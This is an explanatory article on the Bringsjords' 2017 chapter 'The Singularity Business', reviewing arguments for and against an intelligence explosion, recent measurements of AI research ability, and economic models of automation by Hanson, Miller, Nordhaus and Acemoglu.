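# "The Singularity Business": Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord on the economics of AI

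## The chapter, its authors and the idea of the Singularity

"The Singularity Business: Toward a Realistic, Fine-grained Economics for an AI-Infused World" is a book chapter by Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, and Alexander Bringsjord, an entrepreneur who also does research on AI. The Singularity is a supposed future point at which machines exceed human intelligence and then improve themselves far beyond it. Both authors had already expressed scepticism about it in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011), which classed those who expect the Singularity as fideists, people who hold a belief on faith rather than on rational argument or empirical evidence.

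"The Singularity Business" is the fifth chapter of *Philosophy and Computing* (Powers, 2017), between a paper on software error as a limit to scientific inquiry and one on artificial moral agents. Powers drew the papers in the collection from CEPE-IACAP 2015, a joint international conference on the philosophy of computing, and Springer published the book in October 2017. The publication list of the RAIR Lab, the AI and reasoning laboratory that Selmer Bringsjord directs at Rensselaer, gives the chapter's pages as 99 to 119 and links to a preprint whose file name contains the digits 091515, probably a date in September 2015. ChatGPT appeared seven years later, so the Bringsjords were writing before today's language models existed.

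The title describes a step toward a "realistic" and "fine-grained" economics for a world into which AI has spread. In the title, "the Singularity business" could mean commerce or the whole affair of the Singularity, and the bibliographic records include no abstract that would clarify this. The account of the authors' views here is therefore based on their other published work, not the text of the chapter.

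### The authors

Selmer Bringsjord works in logicist AI, which builds and studies machine intelligence as formal reasoning in explicit logics. A logicist system stores what it knows as formulas and applies rules of inference to them. Given the formulas for "every customer who has paid is owed a receipt" and "Ana has paid", it derives "Ana is owed a receipt", and it can produce the proof for someone else to check. Machine learning, the method behind today's language models, instead adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs improve, and the resulting system need not contain a list of stated beliefs. In "The logicist manifesto" (2008), Bringsjord called for logic-based AI to become a field of its own. His faculty profile at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute also lists machine ethics among his research interests and an affiliation with the university's Lally School of Management.

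Bringsjord set out a general position on the limits of machines in the 1992 book *What Robots Can and Can't Be*. The abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Bringsjord Selmer'*, an index of his philosophical papers, gives the thesis in two parts:

1. AI will go on producing machines that can pass stronger and stronger versions of the Turing Test.
2. The attempt by AI and cognitive science to build a machine that is a person will inevitably fail.

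The Turing Test is a test of behaviour. In its usual form, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a stronger version in which the judge can also see the contestants, so the machine's body must pass as human too. Bringsjord expects machines to pass such tests but denies that passing would show they are conscious. In a 2001 paper with Paul Bello and David Ferrucci, he complained that attempts to pass the test had sunk into shallow symbol manipulation designed to trick the judge.

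The case for the second part rests largely on denying that persons are automata, and the book's arguments for that range from free will to Gödel's theorems, which set limits on what a formal system can prove. A later paper, from 1997, argues that computation is reversible, cognition is not, and so cognition is not computation. The inference is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise. Ordinary programs discard information as they run. A programmer can make them reversible by having them record every step, but a brain that computes need not keep such a record. A defender of the computational view can therefore accept that thinking is irreversible in practice and still hold that it is computation. Bringsjord does not accept every argument on his own side. In 2000 he published a refutation of the physicist Roger Penrose's attempt to use Gödel against the computational view of the mind, finding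 a "remarkable number of technical glitches" in it.

The two halves of the 1992 thesis bear on different questions. Whether a machine is a person matters greatly for what people owe it, but much less for its effect on the labour market. An employer who pays for a finished set of accounts has little reason to ask whether the bookkeeper has free will. Someone who accepts the whole thesis can therefore expect machines to take over a great deal of paid work, and the prediction about behavioural tests even supports that expectation.

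According to an undated profile at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's Lally School, the second author, Alexander Bringsjord, has been an entrepreneur for more than 15 years and has a bachelor's degree from Rensselaer and a master's from the University at Albany. He researches the opportunities and risks of AI.

Selmer Bringsjord has continued to debate machine intelligence since the chapter appeared. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo who also contributed to the 2017 volume, drafted the "yes" side of a proposed debate book in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) and named Bringsjord as the author of the "no" side. Rapaport treats AI as the study of how far cognition is computable. On that definition, the dispute is about mathematics and the nature of mind, and sales of AI products do not settle it. Bringsjord still listed a book on whether AI will match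 or exceed human intelligence as forthcoming in 2026.

### The argument for the Singularity

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. Awret, in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal symposium on the subject, reprints the key passage. In numbered steps it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
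2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The word "singularity" came later, from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Awret traces it to a 1983 opinion article, while PhilArchive's topic summary dates it to a 1993 essay.

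Good's argument depends largely on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If a machine surpasses people at everything intellectual, it also surpasses them at engineering, and few critics would dispute that step. But the passage does not show that anyone will build the first such machine, or that each round of design will bring a worthwhile improvement.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill both gaps. Chalmers (2010) began by restating Good's key idea. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the machine itself, it follows that it can design something more intelligent than itself. Chalmers then distinguished three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human,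 and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will arrive before too long.

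A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers was not committed to any of the early dates that popular writers have given for the Singularity.

One of Chalmers's arguments that there will be AI, the argument from emulation, is that the brain is a machine, people will in time be able to copy its workings in a computer, and the copy would be an AI. The step to AI+ depends on how people reach AI. If they use an extendible method, one they can improve to get more intelligent systems, then improving it further should produce systems above the human level. Biological reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents cannot refine it to get steadily cleverer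 children.

The step to AI++ assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without this assumption, machines could keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one that designed it, capability multiplies by about 117 after 50 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, capability levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good's reasoning requires.

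Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are machines running on the newest processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in theory. Real processors have physical limits, so the series must end before then, and a faster machine does not necessarily produce better ideas.

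Bringsjord answered Chalmers in 2012 with a paper whose title calls belief in the Singularity "logically brittle", in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where Chalmers's article had appeared. He needed a new argument because the 1992 thesis does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. Good and Chalmers both require a machine that is very good at design, but it need not be a person. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without artificial persons, unless design of that quality takes something only persons have.

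### Tasks, jobs and substitution

Good and Chalmers don't mention wages, prices or firms in their premises. To work out how machines' abilities affect people's livelihoods, economists use a few further ideas, beginning with the difference between a task and a job. A task is one piece of work, and a job is a set of tasks that one worker does, so a machine can take over some of the tasks without taking over the whole job.

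A baker works eight hours a day and makes 120 loaves, spending three hours on kneading and five on shaping, baking and dealing with customers. The shop's owner then buys a machine that does all the kneading. The machine is a substitute for the baker in kneading, because it does that work in the baker's place. It is a complement to the baker in the other tasks, meaning that it makes the baker's remaining work more productive. An hour of the baker's time used to yield 15 loaves and now yields 24.

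The same machine can shrink the baker's job or enlarge it, depending on how much bread customers buy. If the shop still sells 120 loaves, it needs only five hours of the baker's labour. The loss of the other three hours is labour displacement, in which machines replace people in paid work. If cheaper bread attracts more buyers and sales rise by 60 per cent, to 192 loaves, the baker is back to a full day. If sales rise further, the shop needs another worker. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek discusses whether AI that does part of a job better destroys the profession or raises demand for it.

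The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. For machines and labour, it is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of machines to labour when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines. At zero, the firm uses the two in fixed proportions whatever they cost, like one driver to one bus. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is 1.5, the firm uses 1.5 per cent more machines per worker, so its spending on machines rises by about 0.5 per cent relative to its wage bill. If the elasticity is 0.5, spending on machines falls by about 0.5 per cent relative to wages. Cheaper machines therefore lower labour's share of income if the elasticity is above one and raise it if the elasticity is below one, so knowing what the machines can do is not enough to predict the effect.

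Economists have also tried to predict which tasks machines can take. Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* describes two approaches. One, from an influential 2003 paper by David Autor and colleagues, is based on the nature of the task. It holds that machines can do "routine" tasks, which rest on explicit knowledge that people can readily put into words, but not "non-routine" ones, which rest on tacit knowledge that people struggle to articulate. Setting a timer for the dough is a routine task in this sense, while judging by touch that the dough is ready is non-routine. The other approach is based on the human capability a task requires, such as the social intelligence to calm an angry customer. The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge fits a logicist machine well, since somebody has to state the knowledge before the machine can reason with it.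 It fits machine learning much less well, because a trained system can learn from examples what no one has managed to write down.

Firms and governments also have some choice over whether AI replaces workers or augments them. In an essay on what he calls the "Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that when machines become better substitutes for labour, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. AI that augments people lets them still insist on a share of the value, and in his view it creates more value in total, because it makes new products and services possible. He thought that technologists, executives and policymakers nevertheless have too much incentive to automate.

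A machine of the kind Good defined could substitute for people in every intellectual task at once. Workers could then move to the rest of their job, as the baker moved on from kneading, only if the rest was physical or customers wanted a human being. But a firm would still have reason to hire a person if running the machine for an hour cost more than paying the person to do the same work.

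## Why the authors reject belief in the Singularity

A firm or government has reason to plan for such a machine only if it has grounds for expecting one. The Bringsjords and Paul Bello of the US Office of Naval Research argued in "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" that nobody had adequate grounds. The paper grew out of their 2011 abstract and appeared in 2012 in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. In a more ambitious paper from the same year, "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle", Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that superintelligence cannot be reached by Chalmers's route.

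### The charge of faith

The authors began with a class of events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if rational people who learned of it would significantly change their beliefs and behaviour. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody has yet observed, and temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their model cases were the miracles of the Christian creeds, such as the Resurrection. They considered the Singularity similar in these three respects, though they did not call it supernatural. They defined a believer as someone who expects the Singularity within a century.

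To judge such a belief they borrowed a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, running from "certainly false" to "certain". In the middle are "counterbalanced" propositions, on which a rational person would not bet either way. Above them come "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" (such as that there is a cup on the table in front of you) and "certain" (such as that 1 = 1). The authors then allowed three ways of holding a belief about a weighty, unseen and remote event:

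- The rationalist has a valid deductive argument for it, with premises that are all at least probable.
- The empiricist relies on direct sense perception, perhaps extended by valid deduction.
- The fideist believes with little or no evidence, so that every argument for the belief has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

Nobody has perceived a superintelligent machine, so belief in the Singularity needs an argument. The authors consider Chalmers's the best available. It proceeds from human-level AI to AI that surpasses humans (AI+), and then to superintelligence (AI++). They accept that the argument is valid but attack its premises, chiefly the first, that there will be human-level AI.

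They argued that that premise is not certain, because one can consistently suppose that human minds process information in ways no ordinary computer can, while AI and the process of building it stay within an ordinary computer's limits, so that AI never reaches the human level. The premise is not beyond reasonable doubt either, because one can reasonably doubt that the people who hold this view of the mind are wrong. And it is not evident, because in 2012 anyone could see that a sharp toddler used language better than any machine. No machine could even write a program to compute a simple function from its mathematical description, an exercise teachers set for beginners.

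The authors thought the premises were not even probable. Although work on formal reasoning had begun with Aristotle and hardware had become far faster than the brain, machines still programmed worse than a mediocre novice. The authors also complained that advocates of the Singularity had never explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Having ruled out rationalism and empiricism as grounds for believing in the Singularity, they concluded that only fideism, or reliance on faith, was left.

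The authors' conclusion concerns belief in the Singularity, and they wrote that it "in no way implies" that the Singularity will not come. They compared believers to religious friends whose beliefs may be true even though they hold them on faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord had been harsher in 2011, when they wrote that the belief should not be taken seriously except as "a religious view of the lowest order".

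The step about reasonable doubt is weak. The claim that a defendant's unknown twin committed the murder is logically consistent, but a jury with no evidence of a twin can still convict. To raise a reasonable doubt, the authors needed positive evidence that minds outdo computers, and they cited Bringsjord's other work for it. Michael Anissimov, who commented on the paper in the same volume, suspected that the authors started from an intuition that humans are special and found the arguments afterwards.

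The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI was not even probable, and the evidence for that claim was the state of AI in 2012. Language models now hold conversations and write working programs from a description in plain English. The test for rationalism is also oddly lenient, because a believer could pass it and still hold a belief that is probably false. If each of Chalmers's three premises is 60 per cent likely given the ones before it, each counts as "probable", but the chance that all three are true is only about 22 per cent.

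Vernor Vinge, who gave the Singularity its name, also replied in the same volume. He thought pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics. Science combines reasoning with experiments, but technology forecasts rarely allow them, so planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. Vinge did not mind if some of the people involved were fideists, since entrepreneurs without faith would produce fewer innovations as well as fewer failures. To him, the programming problem looked solvable with the computers of 2012.

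Vinge answered the complaint that nobody had described superhuman intelligence with the example of a machine that passes the Turing Test and is then run much faster. The authors had tried to rule out this kind of answer by arguing that aliens who played perfect chess by running a known algorithm on very fast hardware would not impress anyone as ultraintelligent. Bringsjord still held this view in Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), where he attributed forecasts based on processing speed to "some kind of hardware fetish". He said the hard part is finding out which processes to run and representing them rigorously. But Vinge's machine already has the right processes, because it thinks as well as a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and a human rival would consider it superhuman.

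Vinge's reply succeeds on that point. It is a weaker defence of belief in the Singularity, because a scenario can be worth watching for without being probable. Vinge defended taking the Singularity seriously, which is compatible with most of what the Bringsjords and Bello wrote.

### The argument from computability

The argument in the "logically brittle" paper does depend on what Turing machines can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. But it cannot solve some well-defined problems, such as correctly reporting, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Mathematicians have described more powerful machines in theory. An infinite-time Turing machine, for example, could run a program for infinitely many steps and then check whether it had stopped, but nobody knows how to build one.

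Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered 26 articles and counted Bringsjord's among about seven that were wholeheartedly sceptical, only three of which engaged with the premises in detail. In Chalmers's restatement, with one assumption made explicit, Bringsjord's main argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary AI is a Turing-level system.
2. A Turing-level system can never create a system above the Turing level.
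3. AI++ would have to be above the Turing level. (This is the assumption.)
4. So no series of machines that begins with ordinary AI ever reaches AI++, and at least one of Chalmers's premises is false.

In a supporting argument, Bringsjord claims that human minds are above the Turing level and AI is confined to it, so AI can never reach even the human level. This argument requires that view of the mind to be true, whereas in the fideism paper the authors needed it only to be possible.

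Chalmers's most damaging objection is to the assumption about AI++. If human beings are Turing-level systems, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and the differences in intelligence among them are enormous. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of that range, so machines that compute only what a Turing machine can may still be much more intelligent than Einstein. The objection also counts against the demand in the fideism paper that advocates state the difference between human and superhuman intelligence in terms of the functions each can compute. An old home computer with unlimited extra memory can compute the same functions as the newest supercomputer, so comparing only functions leaves out most of what people mean by ability.

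Chalmers also questioned the claim that a Turing-level machine cannot create something more powerful. The theorem covers only machines limited to their own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, a robot could use them to build a more powerful machine without understanding them, by following computable instructions for collecting and assembling the right materials.

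Chalmers replied to the supporting argument that there is little reason to think people are above the Turing level, and that attempts to prove it from Gödel's theorems fail. This puts the burden of proof on Bringsjord but does not settle the matter. Chalmers added that if people are natural systems and do have powers above the Turing level, something in nature provides them, and engineers might use the same thing in an artificial system. Bringsjord could respond by defining AI as digital computation, but then he would have shown only that digital computers cannot reach the human level. He could also deny that minds are wholly natural, but he would then need a much more controversial premise.

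Chalmers's reply succeeds against the main argument, because being "much more intelligent than people" does not require being "above the Turing level". The supporting argument still holds as a conditional, but hardly anyone can use it, because it requires both that people have powers no computer has and that no engineer can ever reproduce them.

### Doubts about growth

One can be sceptical about the Singularity without claiming any special power for the human mind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad granted for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. But Thorstad doubted that their intelligence would then grow quickly, and at an accelerating rate, until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and Thorstad gave several reasons to expect growth to slow.

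Good ideas become harder to find. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and the industry maintained that pace only by using far more money and labour. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a computation can be made as fast as you like but the remaining tenth cannot be sped up, the whole computation becomes at most ten times faster. Transistors are already only about ten atoms across, so physical limits are close. Exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and similar measures.

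Thorstad also found little support for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, on which the step to AI++ depends. Chalmers had compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invented nothing comparable. This single observation comes from the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. It cannot show that design ability keeps pace with intelligence through many generations of machines.

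These objections are better than Bringsjord's because they can be tested against evidence, but they are not conclusive. In semiconductors, exponential progress continued for four decades while research productivity fell, because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. Thorstad regards that growth in effort as unsustainable. In an intelligence explosion, however, the machines would do the research, and people could run more copies of them. Whether progress continued would then depend largely on whether the machines' research effort grew faster than good ideas ran out.

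### Evidence on AI research

Researchers can now measure part of that effort. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems design AI research experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight tasks, on subjects such as training language models and choosing the data for them. In each run, the system being tested described experiments in words, and a separate AI model wrote the code and ran it. This separate model was the same in every run, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a processor for AI work. The researchers tested 20 models, with six runs per task, and recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two to a task. The best human attempt on each task set the standard.

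Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half the expert's computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

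The study's other results are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 of the models' submissions classified by novelty, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the human submissions, so this result reflects the tasks as much as the models. The tasks also had a clear, quick score, which frontier research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

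The experiment also did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth working on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is more discouraging on that point. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work of human research communities, and the AI agents fell well short of the human level. Groups of agents up to 17 times larger did not close the gap. The main difficulty was turning a general direction into a concrete approach. However, the comparison uses human researchers' choices as the reference, so a good idea that nobody had pursued might get little credit.

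Together these studies weaken the charge that belief in the Singularity rests on faith, but they do not establish that the Singularity will happen. Good's argument needs machines that are better than people at designing machines, and a machine is now better at one part of that work under favourable conditions. Someone who cites this result as evidence for an intelligence explosion may be extrapolating too far, but they are still weighing evidence, which a fideist does not do. The extrapolation can make a large difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off a runaway process rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They called this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

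Informed people still read the evidence differently. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade to expecting it by 2030, partly because of signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. Two weeks later, in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed data. He gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years, arguing that the evidence did not justify a higher figure. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50 per cent.

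Erdil's position does not fit the Bringsjords' categories well. He gives the process a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening soon, which is too low for him to be a fideist about it, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that the risk is large enough to call for a serious plan. Chalmers had made a similar point in 2012, when he wrote that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, well inside the century that the Bringsjords and Bello allowed. Full automation is not yet superintelligence, but it is close to the premise that they considered improbable, and a cautious forecaster now considers it more likely than not.

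### Whether the economics needs these arguments

The title of the 2017 chapter does not show whether the authors repeated either argument there. An economic analysis of machines that take over particular tasks would need neither argument. Wages in an occupation can fall because a machine does some of its tasks cheaply, even if that machine never designs a better one. Even if the computability argument were sound, very few jobs would be safe because of it, since hardly any employer pays for answers that no Turing machine can produce.

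The fideism argument is of limited use to the authors' economics. It cannot justify leaving out the Singularity altogether, because they concede that it may still come. An economist who wants to ignore the possibility needs a reason to think it improbable, and Thorstad's doubts about growth are more useful for that than the objection that believers have not proved their claim.

The authors' scepticism still allows for widespread displacement of workers. In the 2012 paper, they expected that "soon enough" computers would handle all the data needed to coordinate the automated driving of every vehicle on the planet. They denied that these machines would be ultraintelligent and called them just fast processors, but the machines would still do the work of every lorry, bus and taxi driver in the world.

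## The economics the chapter proposes

The catalogue records for the chapter do not outline a model or show which economists the Bringsjords had in mind. Its title uses the words "realistic" and "fine-grained". In the ordinary senses of these words, an economics of AI is realistic if there is good reason to accept its assumptions about machines and markets, and fine-grained if it distinguishes between the things that affect the outcome, such as different tasks. Economists who write about the Singularity have often met only one of these standards.

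Three economists had taken up the subject by the time the Bringsjords wrote. In 2008 Robin Hanson asked how fast an economy would grow once machines matched people. In 2012, in the same collection as the Bringsjords' paper on fideism, James Miller asked how a firm would behave if its product might make money worthless. William Nordhaus then asked whether growth statistics show a Singularity approaching. The first version of his paper came out in September 2015, probably the same month as the Bringsjords' preprint, so it is unlikely to have influenced them much.

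### Hanson and Miller

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson pointed out that growth has sped up abruptly twice, about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. The world economy now doubles every 15 years or so, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought that machines with human-level intelligence could cause such a jump. It takes about 20 years to raise and train a human worker, but a factory could make machine workers as fast as it makes other products. Labour would then no longer be scarce, and wages would fall towards the cost of the machines, so people would have to live on what they owned.

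Two past jumps are too few to show that a third would be of similar size. The mechanism is more convincing than the extrapolation, but it works only if machines can do everything a worker does, and if mines, power stations and building sites can expand as fast as the supply of machine workers.

Miller's paper considers a company trying to build a machine as capable as a person. Success could earn its investors trillions of dollars, or it could make money worthless, either because everything had become abundant or because everyone was dead. Suppose the company can choose between a cautious design that will certainly earn $10 billion and a bold one that is equally likely to earn $30 billion or make money worthless. Shareholders who look only at profit value the bold design at $15 billion and prefer it. They count worthless money as zero whether it comes from abundance or extinction, so the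 company has no financial reason to spend anything on making that outcome a good one. Shareholders could die too, but a small investor who sells does not stop the project and still faces the same danger, without the chance of profit.

Hanson replied in *Robin Hanson on Miller's "Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business"* that Miller had imagined one firm developing an entire system in one go, too quickly for anyone else to react. AI companies sell one version after another, and rivals and governments can examine each, so Miller's scenario is unrealistic. But the bad incentive doesn't depend on that scenario. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, so any company whose worst accident would cost more than the company is worth has too little reason to prevent it.

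Hanson objected that Miller had left out the other firms. He was not objecting to sudden change as such, since he had predicted a larger economic jump than almost anyone.

### How easily machines replace labour

Hanson's forecast assumes that machines can take the place of workers completely. A standard formula shows how much depends on that assumption:

Y = (0.5L^r + 0.5K^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

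Y is output, L is labour, K is the stock of machines, and s is the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines. At the start there is one unit of each input, output is 1, and workers receive half of it. Labour then stays at 1 while the number of machines rises to 100.

If s is 2, then r is 0.5. The part in brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.5, and output is the square of that, 30.25. If s is 0.5, then r is −1, the part in brackets is 0.505, and output is 1 divided by 0.505, or about 1.98. In the second case even a billion machines could not raise output to 2, because there would be too few workers to go with them.

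The table adds two cases. It assumes competitive markets, where the wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour's share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, any elasticity | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5.00 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 1% | 0.50 |

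Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. With an elasticity of 2, labour's share drops from 50 to 9 per cent, but the wage rises more than fivefold because workers get a smaller share of a much larger output. Workers gain nothing only when machines are perfect substitutes for them. Extra machines never lower wages in this formula, but wages can fall when machines become able to do new things, because that changes the formula.

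An elasticity above one also allows growth without more workers. With an elasticity of 2 and a very large stock of machines, each machine adds about a quarter of a unit of output a year. If the owners reinvest a fifth of output in new machines, and none wear out, the stock grows by about 5 per cent a year indefinitely. If the price of machines then halves, the same investment buys twice as many and growth rises to 10 per cent, and a second halving raises it to 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, cheaper machines cannot sustain growth in this way, because output stays below 2 however many machines there are.

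Nordhaus built tests of the Singularity on this reasoning and applied them to US data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (final version 2021). If machines were replacing labour easily enough to set off runaway growth, productivity growth would be speeding up, and both capital's share of income and the amount of capital per unit of output would be rising. Nordhaus also looked at consumer spending. If people readily switch to goods that computing makes much cheaper, a growing share of their spending should go to the goods whose prices are falling fastest.

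Most of the tests were negative. A few trends, including capital's share of income, were moving in the direction expected before a Singularity, but slowly, and Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares GDP with the growth forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known populariser of the Singularity, and also finds no break in the trend. Kurzweil admitted in 2024 that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, although it should have risen according to the theory, and called this a great mystery.

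These results are good evidence that runaway growth had not begun, but weaker evidence about when it might begin, because a small sector can grow very fast for years before it affects the total. Suppose an AI-run sector makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. The whole economy grows by 2.1 per cent in the first year and 2.7 per cent in the fourth, an increase that a statistician could easily attribute to an ordinary upswing. In the seventh year it grows by 7.3 per cent.

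The tests also leave the kind of Singularity unspecified. As *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes, Nordhaus did not distinguish growth that keeps accelerating from growth that becomes infinite on a particular date. Falling machine prices produce the first kind in the example above, while Solomonoff's series of ever-shorter doublings produces the second on paper. The difference hardly matters to a firm or a finance ministry, since 20 per cent growth would already upset most of its plans.

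### Adding up the tasks

Nordhaus worked with totals for the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, started from individual tasks in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). The method relies on Hulten's theorem, a result about small improvements. If a task accounts for 1 per cent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, productivity in the economy as a whole rises by 0.1 per cent. Acemoglu applied this to AI over ten years:

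1. About 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy, are exposed to AI, meaning that it could do them or help substantially with them.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI in about 23 per cent of those, which comes to 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
3. In experiments, AI saved an average of 27 per cent of labour costs on such tasks. Since labour is only part of the cost, the total saving is about 14.4 per cent.
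4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent.

That is the gain for the entire decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu considered this too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. AI will probably help less with harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms, and he lowered the estimate to about 0.53 per cent to allow for this.

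The calculation is useful because anyone who disagrees with the result has to say which number is wrong. Someone might reasonably think all three are too low, because the experiments tested AI from 2023 or earlier and later systems can do much more. Doubling the share of exposed tasks, the share of those that is profitable and the saving on each multiplies the result by eight, to about 5.3 per cent over the decade. Any rich country would welcome that extra growth, but it is far short of a Singularity.

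A larger problem is that Hulten's theorem holds exactly only for small changes. In the formula above, a 1 per cent increase in machines raises output by about 0.5 per cent whatever the elasticity, so an economist doesn't need to know the elasticity. For a hundredfold increase, a calculation that holds each input's share of income at one half gives an output of 10. The true figure ranges from 1.98 to 30.25 for the elasticities in the example, and is higher if machines are perfect substitutes. An estimate can therefore be detailed and well supported for the next few years but reveal very little about the effects of much more capable machines.

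*Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) studies how large changes spread through an economy in which industries buy from one another. In its model, runaway growth is possible only if a finite amount of some other input can replace labour entirely. The model also allows a collapse, which the paper describes as far from improbable. Acemoglu's sum cannot show either outcome because it weights the savings on each task by roughly that task's present importance.

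Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out most of what Good and Chalmers had in mind. It measures savings on work that people already do, and includes little of the value of new products or of AI that speeds up science. This was defensible for a ten-year forecast based on evidence, since nobody had measured those effects well. But the estimate is small partly because of what it excludes, so it does not show that AI cannot transform the economy.

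### Assuming far more capable machines

In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, which coordinates much of the research in American economics, held a conference at Stanford that started from the opposite assumption. The organisers asked the contributing economists to set aside their doubts and suppose that AI would soon become far more capable, perhaps equal to a country of geniuses in a data centre. This approach is somewhat less realistic about the present, but it lets economists work out consequences that Acemoglu's method cannot reach.

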